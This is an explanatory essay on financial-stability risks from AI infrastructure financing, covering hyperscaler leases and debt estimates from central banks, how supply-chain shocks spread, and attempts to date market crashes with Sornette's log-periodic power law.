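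Much of the danger in 2026 comes from contracts that aren't debts. The BIS explains that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres built by other companies, on long contracts with exit clauses. A hyperscaler can use such a clause without defaulting, but the builder may have borrowed on the assumption that the rent would continue.

The contractors who design and build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets, according to the BIS. If hyperscalers cut their spending, these contractors would struggle to replace the lost work, and some would struggle to repay their debts. The BIS also sees a risk that companies have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. In the chain, that would be like discovering after the failure that somebody else also had a claim on the provider's 15 of cash.

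Officials became more worried about these arrangements during the year. In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS paper on the shift from cash flow to debt, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to the economy and the financial system appeared moderate. In April the IMF thought the effect of circular financing on financial stability was modest for the time being. By October it listed a correction in AI-related assets as one of the three main dangers to markets. Borrowing had grown in those six months, but the IMF had also looked at the deals more closely, so it is hard to tell how much of its added concern came from an increase in risk.

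### What the trillions measure

In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It estimated that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. It also expected them to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

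The Bank of England's $4 trillion estimate of potential hyperscaler exposure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as existing debt (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

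The Federal Reserve made a similar count for a slightly different group, which includes Broadcom and Nvidia but not SpaceX. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the results and several other measures.

| Who counted | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Debts, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans of six hyperscalers | Just over $4 trillion |
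| Federal Reserve | Leases that haven't started yet at seven technology companies | Over $1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Those companies' take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of what assets will be worth | Over $2 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing, from all borrowers | Over $1.1 trillion |
| IMF | Revenue commitments in 14 circular deals | $1.4 trillion |

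A *take-or-pay* contract requires the buyer to pay for what it ordered even if it doesn't use it. Fed governor Michael Barr expected the seven largest AI firms to have over $800 billion of ordinary debt by the end of the year. Adding the leases, contracts and guarantees brings the total to about $3.8 trillion, so the two central banks' totals are roughly consistent.

None of these amounts is a forecast of losses. The Federal Reserve notes that its figures for commitments are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, and Barr described the total as a potential maximum. For example, a lease at $10 billion a year for 15 years adds $150 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 6 percent those payments are worth about $97 billion today. The company also gets the use of a data centre for those 15 years. If rents then fell by 40 percent and it could sublet the whole building,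 it would lose about $39 billion, roughly a quarter of the $150 billion.

A guarantee is even less certain to cause a loss, because the company pays only if the asset sells for less than the guaranteed price. The totals also can't be added together, because the same purchase may appear as a commitment by one company, promised revenue at another and the basis for a loan to a third.

On the other hand, the totals leave out companies that are more likely to fail. The Bank of England's total covers the hyperscalers, which are among the most profitable companies in the world, and omits the debts of most neoclouds, developers and builders. Anthropic, for instance, is a customer of the hyperscalers and has made commitments of about $900 billion. If it or another large AI developer couldn't meet such commitments, the hyperscalers would still have to pay for many of the buildings and chips they had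 ordered to serve it.

Estimates of AI's share of the bond market differ for similar reasons. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' share of bond issues by investment-grade companies (those with good credit ratings) at about 8 percent. The IMF's figure is 10 percent, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. The Federal Reserve's is about 31 percent, but it counts all borrowing for advanced computing and excludes banks and other financial companies from the comparison.

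Totals don't show who would bear the losses, which is the most serious gap for tracing contagion. The Eisenberg and Noe method needs the debts between each pair of firms, which can't be worked out from a sum of $4 trillion. The Federal Reserve has partial information on who is exposed. It found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly, hold the riskier layers of data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds, utilities and related borrowers. Much of that is presumably safe, since it includes loans to companies that would survive an AI bust.

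The ECB thinks European banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could lose money through their close links with other financial firms. Barr pointed out that not knowing where the risk lies can itself worsen a sell-off, much as it did with mortgage securities in 2007.

### Furman's case for nervous lenders

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks a crisis like 2008 is unlikely. In his view, the fall in house prices became a crisis only because firms had borrowed overnight against mortgage securities that nearly everyone thought were safe. He argues in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026) that the AI boom has much less of this kind of borrowing.

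His first piece of evidence is that lenders are charging for risk. CoreWeave, a neocloud that borrows to buy Nvidia chips, issued bonds paying 9.6 percent, and by late November investors wanted a yield of about 15 percent to hold them. Insurance against its default cost about 12 percent of the insured amount a year. If bondholders expect to recover 40 percent after a default, that price implies about a 20 percent chance of default each year. The true chance may be lower, because some of the price probably compensates the insurers for bearing risk.

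Leverage is also lower among the lenders. In 2007, some firms holding risky mortgage assets had leverage of 30 to 40 or more. The business development companies that make many private loans today have about a dollar of debt for every dollar of capital, or leverage of about 2, so they could lose about half of their assets before their own lenders lost anything.

The BIS found that loans to the AI and information technology sectors make up about 15 percent of direct lending funds' portfolios. If every one of those loans became worthless, a typical fund with a leverage of 2 would lose 30 percent of its capital. Its investors would bear that loss, but the banks that lend to it would still be safe. A fund that had specialised in AI would lose much more.

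The lenders' own funding lasts almost as long as their loans, which makes overnight runs like those of 2008 unlikely. American household debt has fallen since then from a peak of 98 percent of GDP to 66 percent, and large banks have capital of about 13 percent.

Furman accepts that the risks are growing, and he does not claim that AI investments will pay off soon. The five biggest AI spenders invested about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024 and 95 percent of it over the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9 percent of their investment in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost over $5 trillion within five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt.

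### Schmedders's case for a common customer

Karl Schmedders, a professor of finance at IMD Business School in Switzerland, is more worried that investors may own shares, bonds and private loans that seem unrelated but depend on the same few technology giants (*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, 2026).

One example is Hyperion, a huge data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. A separate company called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion for the project, around 90 percent of its value. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School calculates that the project has $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on the debt. If that cash fell by more than about 11 percent, it would no longer cover the payments.

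Most of the Hyperion venture's cash comes from Meta's rent. The leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave every four years. If Meta leaves, the venture sells the buildings, and Meta has to pay the difference if they sell for less than an agreed minimum. Hyperion's lenders therefore rely on Meta to keep renting and, if it leaves, to cover any shortfall below that minimum.

A second Meta data centre, in El Paso, has a different majority owner and a separate company that borrowed about $12.5 billion. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative, it did the same for both data centres' borrowing companies. An investor who had bought both sets of bonds to spread her risk would still have been relying on the same tenant, Meta.

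CoreWeave depends just as heavily on Microsoft, which provided about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032, which protects CoreWeave's lenders but adds to what Nvidia would have to pay in a slump.

Schmedders argues that losses can spread even if no big customer defaults. A cut in spending plans would be enough to lower the value of several investments at once, and lenders might then refuse to finance new projects or renew old loans. Glasserman and Young consider this kind of loss of confidence more dangerous than defaults alone. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB similarly fears debt could spread a change in investors' mood beyond the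 share market.

### Where they disagree

Furman and Schmedders are partly describing different risks. Furman asks whether AI losses would bring down the financial system, while Schmedders asks whether they would stop companies from borrowing. Both could be right, because the same caution that helps lenders avoid a panic may also lead them to stop lending.

They also measure leverage differently. Furman measures it at the lenders, where it is about 2. At Hyperion it is about 10, because debt makes up 90 percent of the project's value. If the project lost more than a tenth of its value, its owners would be left with nothing and its lenders would start to lose money, unless Meta's guarantee covered the loss. The lenders' large capital would then absorb the losses. High leverage at the projects therefore makes losses more likely, but it doesn't contradict Furman's claim that lenders could bear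 them.

CoreWeave's loans run 24 months longer than its customers' contracts. This is the opposite of the mismatch in 2007, when short-term debt funded long-term assets. CoreWeave's lenders can't suddenly withdraw their money, but the income behind their loans may be gone in a few years. Any defaults would then be spread over several years, more like the telecom bust than the week when Lehman failed.

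High interest rates protect lenders on average, but they can also help cause defaults. If CoreWeave had to replace bonds paying 9.6 percent with new ones paying 15 percent, it would owe another $54 million a year in interest for every $1 billion it refinanced.

Furman's claim about matched maturities is probably the weakest part of his argument, because some private credit funds promise investors regular withdrawals. The BIS reported in June that funds selling to ordinary investors had received a growing number of withdrawal requests, and that some had sold assets to meet them even though their contracts didn't oblige them to. Vamvakidis and Wu add that direct lenders have promised to lend companies cash on demand, so in a crisis investors and borrowers could ask for cash at the same time. Limits on withdrawals make this slower than a bank run, but they can frighten investors in other funds.

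On the evidence so far, Furman has the better case about banks, and Schmedders has the better case about investment in AI itself. November's sell-off in AI shares was a modest test. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds made it worse by reducing their borrowing, but that other markets suffered little. Prices fell without any large AI borrower missing a payment, so the sell-off tested investors' confidence much more than companies' ability to meet their contracts.

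Trouble is more likely on certain contract dates, such as when Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave ends in 2032 or whenever Meta has a chance to leave Hyperion. But a hyperscaler can announce lower spending in any quarter. Builders waiting for their next order would be affected long before any of those dates.

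## How a shock travels along supply chains

A supplier can lose most of its income even if all its customers pay their debts, because they can stop ordering. Economists call the web of firms that buy from one another a *production network*, and a shock can cross it in two directions. Shortages spread downstream, from supplier to customer, as when a car maker can't finish its cars because it has no brake valves. Drops in orders spread upstream, from customer to supplier. If the car maker sells fewer cars, it buys fewer valves, and the valve maker buys less steel.

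Losses from a burst bubble mostly travel upstream, from customers to suppliers. When share prices fall, companies drop the plans for which they had ordered equipment, even though factories are undamaged. The best evidence on supply chains comes from disasters such as earthquakes and storms, which are much easier to study because business decisions don't cause them. Most of that evidence is about missing inputs, which usually matter less at the start of a bust.

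### Cancelled orders

Cisco, the largest maker of internet equipment, sold 30 percent less in the three months to April 2001 than in the previous three months. It wrote off over $2 billion of parts and equipment it no longer expected to sell. Shipments of personal computers fell about 5 percent that year, the first decline since 1985. Sales at the world's chip makers, which supplied both industries, fell 32 percent, from $204 billion to $139 billion. Sales of the machines that make chips fell about 41 percent.

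These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the one for computers is in units and the other two are in dollars, and the price of memory chips had collapsed. But orders often fall more sharply the further a firm is from the final customer, which economists call the *bullwhip effect*.

Stocks of unsold goods are one reason a fall in sales can grow as it moves up a supply chain. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a month and always keeps two months of sales in stock. If its sales fall to 90, the stock it needs falls from 200 to 180, so it orders 20 fewer units than it sold, or 70. The manufacturer's sales therefore fall from 100 to 70, and if it follows the same rule, it cuts its own orders by even more.

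| Units per month | Before | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's sales | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Shop's orders from the manufacturer | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Manufacturer's orders from the parts maker | 100 | 10 | 130 |

Real firms adjust over several months and can't cancel everything, so the swings are smaller. Still, the parts maker can't tell from one month's orders whether the final customers have cut their spending by a tenth or stopped buying. The effect reverses during a boom, when firms that are building up inventories make demand look stronger than it is.

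World trade fell in a similar way after the panic of 2008. The volume of goods traded dropped by about 12 percent in 2009, while world output fell by about 2 percent. Much of the gap arose because households and companies put off buying cars and machines, which, together with their parts, make up a far larger share of trade than of total spending. If these goods and parts were 10 percent of spending and 40 percent of trade, cutting purchases of them by a quarter would lower total spending by 2.5 percent and trade by 10 percent.

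Along with cancelled orders, trouble at banks reduced exports, because exporters rely on banks to finance shipments. Mary Amiti and David Weinstein found that Japanese exporters lost more foreign sales when their banks were in trouble.

### Why shocks to single industries don't average out

Economists long assumed that the troubles of single industries would cancel out across a large economy. If the sectors are independent and each varies by s percent, the total varies by

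s × √(Σ wᵢ²)

where wᵢ is the weight of sector i in the total. A hundred equal sectors that each vary by 10 percent give a total that varies by only 1 percent. With 10,000 sectors, it varies by 0.1 percent.

In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012), Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues showed that this reasoning fails when many sectors depend on the same supplier. If one sector has a weight of 0.3 and the other 99 share the rest equally, the total varies by about 3.1 percent. Splitting the others into thousands of smaller sectors only reduces this to 3 percent. In their model, a sector has a weight of about 0.3 if all hundred sectors spend 30 percent of their costs on its product, even if households buy very little of it.

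The weight also counts indirect customers. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) describes how a shock passes in layers, from a firm to its buyers and then to their buyers. If each layer adds 30 percent as much as the one before, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 times the first layer.

In 1997 data on 474 American industries, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a few sectors supplied a disproportionate share of the inputs used across the economy. They estimate that when the economy is divided into n sectors, its variation falls more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as n grows. The old argument assumed that it falls as 1/n^0.5. By their estimate, going from 100 sectors to 10,000 would cut the variation by at most half, while the old argument implies a cut of nine-tenths.

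In this model, the effect of a shock depends on how unequal the sectors are as suppliers, and depends little on the number of links between them. The number of links matters more in networks of debts, where adding links can help absorb a small loss or spread a large one.

Total output could also vary this much without a dominant supplier if sectors tend to rise and fall together. With a hundred equal sectors, a correlation of just under 0.09 between any two would make the total vary by 3.1 percent. A bubble can easily cause that much correlation, since many industries sell to the same booming customers and borrow from the same optimistic lenders. We therefore can't tell from total output alone whether a recession spread along supply chains or hit many industries at once.

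### Inputs that are hard to replace

Hulten's theorem (1978) states that in an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's sales. This implies that an industry's size is a good guide to how much damage its troubles can do. However, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) that a large shock to an industry can do much more damage than its sales would suggest if its product is hard to replace.

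For example, suppose that an input makes up 5 percent of a producer's costs and its supply falls to a fraction x of normal, while all other inputs stay the same. A standard formula for the producer's output, as a share of normal, is

[0.05 × x^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.95]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the *elasticity of substitution*. It is close to 0 if producers need a fixed amount of the input and high if they can easily use something else.

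| Fall in the input | Output lost if it is easy to replace (σ = 3) | Output lost if it is hard to replace (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 30 percent | 1.6 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.8 percent | 13 percent |
| 80 percent | 4.9 percent | 58 percent |

A shortage of 10 percent does almost the same damage in both cases, so even a long record of small disruptions is little help in predicting the damage from a large one. When Baqaee and Farhi include this effect, their estimate of the damage that the oil shocks of the 1970s did to world output almost triples.

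### What disasters show

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) tested whether companies can replace a supplier that gets into trouble. They studied 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013, such as hurricanes, floods and blizzards, each of which did at least $1 billion of damage. Listed American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, and Barrot and Sauvagnat used these disclosures to link suppliers to 2,051 customers. They left out pairs of firms within 300 miles of each other, so that the same disaster was unlikely to have hit both.

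When a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with average growth of about 10 percent. This is surprisingly large, because the suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs. There was no such fall when a disaster hit a former or future supplier, so the damage probably came through the supply link.

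Customers suffered mainly when the supplier was hard to replace. Their growth fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when they lost a supplier of specialised goods, but by close to zero when the goods were standard. The gap was smaller when Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specialisation by the supplier's research spending or patents.

The customers' other suppliers also lost 3.8 points of growth, although the disaster hadn't hit them. A company that can't get one essential part has less use for the others, so it cancels orders with the suppliers that make them. For every dollar of sales that the suppliers hit by the disaster lost, their customers lost $2.40. That ratio may not apply to the whole economy, because the sample includes only listed firms and suppliers that depended heavily on one customer.

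The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 let researchers follow a shock further. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of who supplied whom among about 750,000 firms. They compared sales growth at firms with links to the disaster area and at firms further away in the network.

| Link to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, in percentage points |
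|---|---|
| Their customers | 3.8 |
| Their customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Their suppliers | 3.1 |
| Their suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

In the study, losing orders from customers hurt firms almost as much as losing parts from suppliers. This is probably the study's most relevant result for a burst bubble, although a bust can end a customer's demand for years, while an earthquake might close the customer for only a few months. Whether the shock spread to suppliers or to customers, its effect on firms two steps away was still about 70 percent as large as on firms one step away.

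The four prefectures worst hit by Japan's 2011 earthquake produced only 4.6 percent of the country's output. Their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues estimate from a model that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 points, and that it would have lowered it by 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

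Supply chain links therefore roughly doubled the damage, but this estimate depends on how easily firms in the model can replace their inputs. Power shortages also complicate the comparison because large users in eastern Japan had to cut their electricity use by 15 percent that summer.

### Maps of whole economies

In several countries, value-added tax records show how much each firm sold to each other firm. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used such records to map the links between 91,595 Hungarian firms. They simulated the failure of each firm in turn, with its customers losing inputs and its suppliers losing orders. They define a firm's *economic systemic risk index* as the share of national output affected if the firm fails and nobody replaces it.

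Thirty-two firms, or 0.035 percent of the total, could each affect about 23 percent of output. Only 165 firms could each affect more than 1 percent. About two-thirds of the 32 depended on one another so heavily that if one stopped, they all did. The others supplied this group. Some of the 32 were small, so a list of the largest companies would have missed them.

These numbers depend heavily on which inputs firms can do without. The main simulation assumes that manufacturers need all their physical inputs but can manage for a while without services such as consulting. If every firm needed every input, 66 firms could each affect about 42 percent of output. If firms could partly make up for the loss of any input, the group of extremely dangerous firms would disappear.

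The Japanese earthquake's disaster area contained over 20,000 of the firms in the credit agency's records, yet Japan's growth fell by only about half a percentage point. Most of those firms kept operating or soon recovered. The Hungarian simulation leaves out such recoveries, so its figures are better for identifying which firms to watch than for forecasting losses.

Most countries only have tables of trade between whole industries. A follow-up study, *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2024), measured how much accuracy is lost by using them. It used data on 243,399 Hungarian firms and 1.1 million supply links to simulate the Covid-19 shock of early 2020 and 1,000 artificial shocks of the same size in each industry. The industry tables understated the loss of output by up to 37 percent.

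The main reason is that firms in the same industry differ so much. On average, two such firms had only 23.5 percent of their sales and 19.3 percent of their purchases in common, measured by the industries they traded with. In the study's small example, a firm fails and its industry loses a quarter of its output. An industry table would predict losses of 12.5 percent in one industry further down the chain and 16.7 percent in another. On the map of firms, either the first industry loses 25 percent and the second loses nothing, or the first loses nothing and the second loses 33 percent, depending on which firm failed.

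Failures can also do more damage together than separately. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, simulated the failure of pairs of companies in Ecuador. In the country's shrimp and shellfish supply chain, losing the largest cargo handler would cut output by 6.5 percent, and losing a much smaller one would cut it by 0.2 percent. If both failed, output would fall by 35 percent, because their customers would run out of alternatives.

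The joint failure of the most extreme pair of firms in the national network did 257 times as much damage as their separate failures combined. Among two million pairs picked at random, only 0.14 percent did more than four times the expected damage, and most of those had little effect on the economy. The researchers found the dangerous pairs only by searching for them. A bust makes joint failures more likely than chance alone would, because it tends to hurt competitors at the same time.

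Nobody can map the supply links between US firms from tax records, because the United States is the only OECD country without a value-added tax. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) describes a substitute method that needs only industry tables and the sizes of firms. The method generates random links between firms so that the totals match the published ones. It can reasonably estimate how far a typical shock would spread, but because the links are random, it can't identify which real firm would be hit next.

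### Why Ford wanted help for its rivals

In November 2008, Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked the US Senate to support General Motors and Chrysler, Ford's main American competitors. Car sales had fallen by about a third in a year. In *Testimony of Alan R. Mulally* (2008), he said that Ford had built 219,000 fewer vehicles in North America that summer than a year earlier, a cut of 34 percent. Ford's suppliers had many orders cancelled as a result.

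Mulally feared that these cancellations would leave Ford short of parts. He said the American car makers had over 90 percent of their suppliers in common. If a rival went bankrupt, its suppliers would lose orders and no bank would lend to them, so they would stop shipping to all their customers. Ford kept hardly any parts in stock, so he expected its factories to be affected "within days -- if not hours".

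Mulally told the Senate in December that the overlap was 80 percent, so even Ford seems to have had only a rough idea of it. He expected Ford to have enough cash for 2009 unless a rival went bankrupt or the economy got much worse. He was also asking for a $9 billion credit line for Ford, so his testimony was partly self-interested. But companies seldom ask the government to save their competitors, which makes his warning more credible.

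Chrysler and General Motors filed for bankruptcy in the spring of 2009, and Ford kept producing. But the government financed both companies through bankruptcy and had also offered up to $5 billion to support their suppliers, so this outcome doesn't show that Mulally was wrong. It suggests that the danger came less from bankruptcy itself than from suppliers going unpaid.

### What stops a chain

Stocks of parts give a firm time to find another supplier. *Fragmentation of production amplifies systemic risks from extreme events in supply-chain networks* (Colon, Brännström and colleagues, 2020) points out that they also protect other firms, because a firm that keeps producing doesn't pass the shortage on. An individual firm pays the full cost of its stocks but gets only part of this benefit, so it will probably hold too little. However, stocks worsen the effect of cancelled orders, because a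 firm with a lot of unsold goods can stop ordering for months, as in the example of the shop.

Substitutes can sometimes be found quickly. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the factory that made nearly all of Toyota's brake valves, and within days Toyota had to close most of its Japanese assembly lines. Dozens of other firms improvised ways to make the valves, and the lines were running almost normally about a week later. A supplier that loses orders in a bust has a harder problem, because it needs new customers when every firm in the industry is cutting back. A supplier that sells to several industries is safer. If telecom companies buy 20 percent of its output and halve their orders, it loses a tenth of its sales.

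Suppliers can also stop a shock from spreading by giving a customer more time to pay. Most firms already let customers pay weeks after delivery, and a supplier has good reason to be patient with a customer whose future orders it needs. Emilia Garcia-Appendini and Judit Montoriol-Garriga found that American companies with plenty of cash before the crisis of 2007 and 2008 gave their customers more of this credit during the crisis. But a supplier can only wait for its money if it has cash or can borrow, and the suppliers that Mulally worried about had no cash and could not borrow.

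## Attempts to date a crash from patterns in prices

Firms rarely publish the contracts, holdings and supply links that would show where losses will spread, but prices are public within seconds. Many researchers, a good number of them physicists, have therefore searched prices alone for signs of an approaching crash.

The best known of those who have tried to date crashes from price patterns is Didier Sornette, formerly of ETH Zurich. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025), he argues that people are surprised by crises mainly because they fail to recognise the signs. Before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, he writes, growth accelerated, volatility was often stable or falling, and assets increasingly moved together. He doesn't claim that such signs give the exact moment of a crash, and compares the forecaster to a doctor, who can recognise risk factors without knowing which day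 the patient will fall ill.

Part of this claim has independent support. Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that industry run-ups were more likely to crash if they had accelerated, although volatility had tended to rise in those cases. But such patterns are easy to find in hindsight, so the many forecasts Sornette has published are a better test of the claim.

### A formula with an end date

Sornette developed his main method with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit. It starts from Blanchard and Watson's bubble, in which the price has to grow faster when a crash becomes more likely. If traders copy one another more and more, the hazard rate climbs towards a critical time, tc, and the price accelerates with it. Competition between trend followers and investors who care about fundamental value adds waves, which get shorter as tc approaches. The result is the *log-periodic power law*:

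ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

A is the logarithm of the price at tc. B is negative and determines how far the price is below that level before tc, while m determines how sharply the price accelerates. C sets the height of the waves, ω their spacing and φ their position.

Suppose ω is 6.36, a typical value in fits to past crashes. The time left until tc then shrinks by a factor of 2.7 from one wave to the next, so peaks 365, 136 and 51 days before tc are followed by peaks 19 and 7 days before it. An analyst who has seen the first three peaks can work out tc from the gaps between them. But if she dates the third peak five days too late, her estimate of tc will be 13 days too late.

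With an m of 0.33, also typical, the hazard rate rises almost fivefold as the time left falls from 100 days to 10. The total chance of a crash before tc still stays below 100 percent, which is why investors in the model are willing to hold on. The critical time is when the accelerating phase ends and a crash is most likely, but the price may also level off without one. Wang and Chen note that the theory describes the hazard of a crash and doesn't fix its date. *A case study of speculative financial bubbles*, on South African shares, reports that about two in three bubbles end in a crash or significant correction. Even a perfect estimate of tc would therefore give a false alarm about a third of the time.

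### How firmly prices fix the date

Fitting the formula means choosing seven numbers that bring the curve as close as possible to past prices. Once a computer has picked tc, m, ω and φ, it can solve for the other three directly. *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011) simplifies the search further by tying two more of the numbers to tc. Nobody knows exactly when a bubble began, so analysts repeat the fit for many starting dates. For each day, *The 2020 Global Stock Market Crash* (2021) fits the formula to 125 windows, from 30 to 650 days long, and treats the share of acceptable fits as a measure of confidence.

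The estimated date can depend on tiny differences in fit. Shanghai shares peaked on 12 June 2015. In *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016), the best fit to the 180 days up to the peak gives 7 July as the end of the bubble, while another fit, only about 1 percent worse, gives 18 June. *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019) cites work by Guilherme Demos and Sornette, who found that the start of a bubble is much easier to pin down than its end.

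Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) explain in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* that if you change tc, the estimated crash date, and adjust the position of the waves to match, the curve fits past prices almost as well as before. Adding or removing a single day of data can therefore move the estimated date a long way. The South African study is more encouraging because its estimates of tc barely changed with the starting date.

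Both sides have tested the method on artificial prices that follow the formula except for random noise. Brée and colleagues generated 1,000 such series, modelled on the Hong Kong crash of 1987. The average estimate of the crash date was right from about 60 trading days before the crash. But a forecaster has only one series, and the typical error for a single series was half the time remaining. With 60 days left, the 95 percent range for the crash date runs from today to 120 days away.

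In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) found a typical error of 20 days when dating a crash 60 days ahead in artificial prices, which they consider significant skill. By their figures, the crash would most likely come between about 15 and 95 days after the forecast. That would be very useful if real prices followed the model's formula as closely as the artificial ones. But in *Computational LPPL Fit to Financial Bubbles* (2010), the best fits to historical bubbles always put the end later than it came.

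A close fit doesn't show that the formula is the right one, either. The economist James Feigenbaum found that it also fitted well some distance away from a crash, a criticism that *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021) discusses. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) describes a test outside finance in which the formula explained at least 99.6 percent of the variation in smooth curves that contained no waves. When there were real waves, the formula predicted the end 400 steps ahead, to within about six steps. The method works well on data with real waves, but an analyst can't tell from the quality of the fit whether her data has them.

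### The sealed forecasts

In November 2009, Sornette's group began the Financial Bubble Experiment to answer the charge that it publicised only its successes. The researchers wrote down their forecasts and published a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that would change if anybody altered the text. They promised to reveal every forecast about six months later. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) report the first round in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*.

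| Asset | Dates given a 60 percent chance of containing the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped in the window, and an 11 percent fall came about a month after it |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had slowed a month or two before the forecast, and the largest later fall was 0.7 percent |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13 percent fall began in the window |
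| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12 percent fall began in the window, followed by a rebound |

The group counted its forecasts for Brazil and gold as successes. It concluded that the bond bubble had ended before the forecast and that the cotton bubble was still growing. However, it acknowledged that it had not defined success in advance. Gold is a doubtful success because by September 2011 its price was more than 50 percent above its December 2009 peak.

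In the second round, in May 2010, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven bubbles and gave dates for the end of four. It gave a 60 percent chance that the Nasdaq bubble would end between 5 July and 12 August. The index had peaked in late April and hit its summer low just before that window opened, so the forecast looks wrong.

The third round was much larger. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles that November and gave dates for 25. They later scored their own dates, calling the scores "somewhat subjective". Fifteen dates got the best score of 1, five got 0, three got −1, and two had no score listed.

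That record is weaker than it looks, because at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data the group used. Most of the successes therefore came from a single worldwide dip, and many of the windows opened within days of it. Cotton, which got the top score, fell sharply in November but then climbed to a record of over $2 a pound in March 2011, far above its November peak. To show that the dates were better than chance, the group would also have to compare them with randomly chosen ones.

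Sornette's most impressive forecast was probably in June 2005, when he and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that the boom in American house prices would end around the middle of 2006. Prices peaked early that year. Other public forecasts failed, including one from 2002 in which the same two researchers used a version of the formula to predict how the slump in American shares would continue. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction* (2009) replies to critics that forecasts of how a slump will continue should be recorded separately from forecasts of when a bubble will end, which is fair as long as someone keeps both records.

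### Which crashes count

Sornette and colleagues apply the formula only to *endogenous* crashes, which grow out of a bubble, and exclude *exogenous* ones, which result from outside news. In a list of 49 extreme falls in various markets, Johansen and Sornette classed 25 as endogenous and 22 as exogenous. About two-thirds of the falls in national share indices were endogenous. By these counts, the formula doesn't apply to between a third and a half of crashes, and a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which kind is coming.

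In September 2017, Bitcoin fell about 28 percent in two weeks without showing the pattern. In *Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?*, Bianchetti, Ricci and Scaringi (2017) suggested that the fall was exogenous, a reaction to news of Chinese restrictions. They may be right, but if analysts call a crash exogenous because the formula missed it, no missed crash can count against the formula.

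Results also depend on what counts as a crash. One study claimed that the method gave few false alarms, because all five bubbles it identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 came before well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues instead counted every fall of more than 15 percent within 12 weeks. They found 12 such falls, and only two followed one of the five bubbles.

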